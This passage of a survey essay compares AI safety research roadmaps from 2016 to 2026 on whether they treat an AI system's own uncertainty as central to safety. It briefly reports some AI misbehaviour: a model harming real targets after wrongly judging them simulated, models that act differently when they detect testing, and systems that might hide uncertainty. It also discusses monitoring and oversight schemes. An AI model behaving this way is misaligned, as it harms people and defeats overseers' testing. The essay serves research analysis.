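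The paper therefore meets the first two conditions but not the third, because it treats the five problems separately and does not make safety depend on any one of them. Ten years later, some of the five are much more prominent than others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, has headings for reward hacking and scalable oversight but none for distribution shift or safe exploration.

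MIRI's agenda of the same year, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, lists "inductive ambiguity identification" first among its eight research topics. This means detecting cases that the training data leave undetermined and asking about them. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with an old parable about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network learned only to measure brightness. A better system would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day. It could then ask someone to label a picture of an American tank in sunshine, because the answer would rule out the brightness hypothesis.

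The agenda also explains why the methods of the time were inadequate. A Bayesian classifier assigns high uncertainty to the sunny American tank only if it has a variable for brightness. Most guarantees for active learning, in which a system chooses what to ask about, assumed very simple hypotheses or test cases from a known distribution. The second assumption fails if using the system changes the data, for example because the Soviets start disguising their tanks. Conformal prediction can produce sets of answers that include the right one 95% of the time, but Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. They found this kind of guarantee in KWIK learning.

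MIRI's agenda lists the topic first but does not make it central. *New paper*, which announced the agenda, presents it as one way to give up some autonomy in exchange for safety. A system could act entirely alone, or it could do only what a trusted person would do. A system that pauses over ambiguous cases is still fairly autonomous, and MIRI considered this "probably too mild a restriction on its own". It hoped that systems combining several of the eight listed features would justify much more confidence than systems with only one.

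The announcement also describes conservative concepts, which let a system be careful without asking. For example, a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. With ambiguity identification, it detects that it is unclear whether cats are food and asks, whereas with a conservative concept of food it assumes that they are not.

MIRI planned to spend about half its research time on the new agenda. Its work on getting AI systems to ask for guidance when the data are ambiguous produced some initial results but no finished method. In 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research.

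### From robustness to safety engineering, 2018 to 2022

In 2018, DeepMind's safety team divided the field into specification (defining what a system should do), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use). The team's post, *Building safe artificial intelligence*, describes a cleaning robot that has only worked in homes without pets, then meets a pet in an office and washes it with soap. The post lists uncertainty estimates and cautious generalisation among the ways to make systems robust, but it surveys the field and does not develop research questions about them. CSET used the same three categories in a 2021 introduction to AI safety. By 2025, Google DeepMind was instead organising its own roadmap according to who intends the harm.

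*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, gives more space to noticing unfamiliar situations. One of its four main areas is monitoring, which includes detecting anomalies and making models' stated confidence match their accuracy. These tools are largely for the people who operate a system. The paper calls for detectors with few false alarms, for instance, because operators who hear too many stop paying attention. It sets clear research questions about detection but says much less about what an agent should do when it is uncertain, so it only partly meets the first condition.

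Rueß and Burton's *Safe AI* (2022), from the German research institutes fortiss and Fraunhofer, comes closest to meeting the test among the earlier roadmaps. It proposes an engineering framework for reducing uncertainty until people can have tolerable confidence that a system will behave safely. But much of this is the engineers' uncertainty about the system and its surroundings. They could reduce it by testing a coffee robot in a thousand kitchens, even if the robot had no way to represent uncertainty.

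The paper's main difficulty, that nobody can list every condition of an open environment in advance, is still unsolved. Google DeepMind's 2025 roadmap has the same problem with one of its proposed safety arguments, that a system is safe because training gave it the right incentives. The roadmap acknowledges that it is unclear how to show that the training covered enough of the situations the system may meet.

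### The UK's funding agenda

The Alignment Project is a funding programme led by the UK AI Security Institute. One of its research areas, set out in the institute's *Probabilistic Methods*, is about uncertainty and includes three quite different lines of work.

Low probability estimation aims to calculate how often a model will show a behaviour that is too rare to find by random testing. If a model acts harmfully on one request in 10 million, a test of 1,000 random requests has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching it, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day would see about ten cases daily. UK AISI is particularly concerned about systems that misbehave only in the rare cases where human supervision is bound to fail. In this research, the people testing the model are uncertain about its behaviour, and the model itself does nothing to address that uncertainty.

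Another line of work supports Bengio's Scientist AI, the non-agentic predictor. Reinforcement learning usually pushes a model towards the single answer with the highest score. Bengio's group instead uses generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce each answer in proportion to its score. If "the vase is junk" scores 6 and "the vase is treasured" scores 4, ordinary training would tend to produce "junk" every time. A well-trained GFlowNet would produce "treasured" 40% of the time, so a system that samples from it would still consider the dangerous possibility.

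Researchers can check those proportions by counting when there are two hypotheses, but when there are a vast number, they can't easily draw samples from the ideal distribution to compare with the network's output. They therefore don't know how to measure the network's quality efficiently, which UK AISI lists as an open problem. UK AISI also asks what language the prior over hypotheses should use, and how the system's honesty compares with that of existing models.

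The remaining line of work seeks ways to write a model's reasoning in a more formal language. A model might number its claims, define its terms and link its arguments in a graph, so that a person or program could see which conclusion depends on which doubtful step. One question is how to let a model revise one part of its argument without rewriting the rest.

All three lines have detailed research questions, so the area easily meets the second condition. Only the work on Scientist AI makes safety depend on a system's own uncertainty, but most of the problems it lists are about getting the probabilities right, and it hardly covers how to choose a safe fallback.

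### Google DeepMind's approach

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give uncertainty a supporting role in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, their safety plan for AI systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their main defences are training a model to have the right goals and, if that fails, limiting the damage through monitoring and computer security. They write that robust training and monitoring benefit significantly from models that maintain uncertainty, and may require them.

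During training, developers can use uncertainty to decide what data to add. If the coffee robot is unsure about vases, its developers can include more vases before they release it. In monitoring, uncertainty can determine which actions to review more closely. If a monitor that uses little compute reads a million actions a day and passes on the 0.5% it is least sure about, a more capable monitor that uses more compute needs to read only 5,000. Neither use requires the agent to act differently when it is unsure.

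Another part of the plan, "safer design patterns", covers cautious behaviour. Developers could train a system to check with the user before important, irreversible actions, or to pause if the user reacts unexpectedly badly. In these examples, high stakes or the user's reaction trigger the caution, and the system may not need to recognise that a situation is beyond its abilities. Shah and colleagues warn that using these patterns may mean giving up other things people want from the system.

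The roadmap describes four kinds of argument that a system is safe: it cannot do severe harm, supervisors would catch it misbehaving, training gave it the right incentives, or researchers understand its internals well enough. None relies on the system knowing when to stop, so the roadmap does not meet the third condition.

One reason is the plan's scope, which excludes mistakes. Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a case where a system doesn't know that its action will do harm, and misalignment as a case where it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. In their example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They argue that ordinary safety engineering works well where there is no adversary, and that it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. To reduce AI mistakes, they recommend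 making systems more capable, releasing them in stages, checking the safety of each action, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes.

"Severe" means serious enough to significantly harm humanity, and the authors say that a self-driving car crash would not qualify. The plan therefore covers only some of the cases that Plaut groups together. It excludes the Tempe crash, and also the broken vase if nobody told the robot that its owner treasured it. It includes the CoinRun agent's behaviour because the authors count goal misgeneralization as a source of misalignment.

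The argument about human mistakes is weaker for AI than it looks, because people usually make different mistakes at different times, while copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once. Waymo's cars did this when they asked for help together during the San Francisco blackout. The line between a mistake and misalignment can also be hard to draw. Claude Mythos 5 harmed real targets after clearly biased reasoning led it to conclude that they were simulated. This mistake could also count as misalignment, because Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" broadly enough to include harm from a learned bias. Some failures to act on doubt therefore fall within their scope.

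### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) grew out of a conference in April 2025 with participants from 11 countries. The second edition followed a meeting in May 2026 with participants from 13. Both cover general-purpose AI, and the newer one explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Neither has a heading for uncertainty awareness. In the development and control chapters of the 2026 main report, the idea appears in these places:

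| Topic | What the 2026 report says about uncertainty or novelty | Space |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | In assistance games, a system infers a user's goals under uncertainty | One sentence, then one on open problems |
| Truthfulness | Nothing on calibration or on saying "I don't know" | None |
| Red-teaming | Testers should check systems in novel contexts | One sentence |
| Quantitative verification | Researchers could set bounds on how likely a behaviour is | One paragraph |
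| Monitoring | Anomaly detectors are one type of monitor | Part of a list |
| Highly capable systems | Scientist AI could estimate whether an agent's action is unsafe and block it | One paragraph |

Only the sentence on assistance games describes an agent whose own uncertainty guides its actions. The others describe the uncertainty of testers, monitors or a separate predictor. According to the paragraph on Scientist AI, some approaches could also guarantee that unsafe actions are detected within known error bounds. These guarantees require, among other conditions, that the true theory is one the predictor considers.

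Bengio and Russell both sat on the steering committee, and the idea appears most clearly in the passages on Scientist AI and assistance games, two approaches from their research. These passages may therefore reflect the committee's membership more than wide agreement that the topic is a priority.

The 2026 edition also gives the idea somewhat less attention than the 2025 edition did. The 2025 edition included the question of how developers could gradually remove ambiguities from a specification through active learning or "goal ensembling", which presumably means maintaining several candidate goals at once. The 2026 chapter on specification no longer includes this question. The 2025 edition also had a separate section on systems with guaranteed safety. The 2026 edition reduces it to part of a paragraph on verification, and describes current methods as neither common nor practical for frontier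 systems.

### Plaut's six questions

Plaut's February 2026 agenda is the only one of these roadmaps that meets all three conditions. It divides the research into three questions about detecting unfamiliar or uncertain situations and three about acting in them.

| Question | Finished work | Proposed next |
|---|---|---|
| A1. Why do existing detectors succeed or fail where safety matters, and how can they improve? | Tests of detectors in CoinRun | Find out why established detectors did badly there |
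| A2. How do AI models handle uncertainty? | Tests of whether language models' probabilities predict right answers | Move beyond multiple-choice questions |
| A3. What theory describes distribution shift where safety matters? | None directly | Guarantees that improve when the shift is small |
| B1. How can an agent learn by asking a mentor a limited number of times? | CoinRun with a mentor, and proofs about asking for help | Let the agent learn from the mentor's demonstrations |
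| B2. How can an agent learn cautiously without help? | Proofs about abstaining | Learn from close calls |
| B3. How do existing systems respond to unfamiliar situations? | Tests of language model agents that may quit | Look for goal misgeneralization in language models |

The proposal about close calls addresses a problem that the proofs leave open. A driver who misses another car by a few centimetres does no damage but learns that the manoeuvre was dangerous. An agent could learn about irreparable errors in the same way, without making one. The mathematics is difficult because the existing proofs assume that similar situations have similar results, but a near miss and a crash are almost identical situations with completely different results.

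Plaut distinguishes this programme from scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker systems can supervise stronger ones. In scalable oversight the overseer usually has to find the problem, whereas in Plaut's approach the agent finds it and calls the overseer. The agenda also covers agents that have no overseer to call.

Plaut's case for safety needs both halves of the programme, since noticing an unfamiliar situation achieves nothing if the agent carries on regardless. The idea is therefore central to the agenda, but Plaut presents misgeneralization as one useful way among others to look at AI safety and does not offer a complete solution. The agenda is also much smaller than the Singapore Consensus, with five projects finished by one researcher and a group of collaborators. It cites neither *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* nor MIRI's agenda, although both had asked very similar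 questions ten years earlier.

### Why others put different work first

Some dangers have little to do with uncertainty. A system that helps a criminal write malicious software may understand the request perfectly. The 2026 Singapore Consensus puts misuse first among its updated priorities, and reports that AI-generated videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. It also prioritises open-weight models, which it estimates are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Anyone who can download and retrain such a model could probably train it not to stop and ask.

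Work on oversight has a different justification. Shah and colleagues expect that AI systems may become more capable than the people who supervise them. Asking for help is useful only if the person can tell which action is safe. They therefore want to improve the overseer's judgement first. In one approach, two copies of a model point out to a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. This could also help an agent that asks for advice, because the person answering would be better informed.

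The 2026 Consensus also raises concerns about systems that resist oversight. Some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes test results less trustworthy. Such a system might also hide its uncertainty. Plaut relies on training to prevent that, so this approach offers little reassurance to people planning for cases where training fails.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could provide an independent check. Shah and colleagues hope it will reveal whether a model's explanation matches its actual reasoning, though they admit the field is still too immature for this. Such a check might also show whether a model that reports confidence has internal signs of doubt. The 2026 Consensus says it is unclear how much practical value the newer techniques add over simpler ones. Supporters rank interpretability higher for its potential rather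 than its results, because it could help with many problems at once, including deception, which uncertainty estimates alone do not solve.

Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that very powerful systems will arrive by 2030, so they also prefer methods that developers can quickly add to current training. That would include an instruction to stop and ask, but not a guarantee that requires exact distances between situations. They still support some investment in slower theoretical work.

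Finally, researchers may already be working on a topic that ranks low on a safety roadmap. Plaut sees little value in designing another general-purpose detector, because machine learning researchers already study detection under at least seven names, including anomaly detection and novelty detection. Far fewer study agents that can do irreparable harm, so existing research explains why roadmaps neglect detection better than it explains why they neglect cautious action.

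The table applies the test to every roadmap. Its last column gives the main use that each one makes of uncertainty.

| Roadmap | Named as an aim? | Research questions? | Does the safety case depend on it? | Main use of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | Yes, within two of five problems | Yes | No | A trigger for caution |
| Taylor and colleagues (2016) | Yes, first of eight topics | Yes | No | A trigger for asking |
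| DeepMind's safety team (2018) | Partly | No | No | One of many ways to make a system robust |
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) | Mostly noticing | Yes | No | A property to measure, so that operators get a warning |
| Rueß and Burton (2022) | Partly | Yes | Partly | A quantity for engineers to measure and reduce |
| UK AISI, probabilistic methods | Mostly measuring | Yes | In one of three lines of work | A property to measure and the basis of a guarantee |
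| Shah and colleagues (2025) | As an aid to other methods | Some | No | A guide to what to train on and what to check |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | No | A few | No | A way to clear up ambiguous goals |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | No | Very few | No | The basis of a possible guardrail |
| Plaut (2026) | Yes | Six | Yes | A trigger for asking or abstaining |
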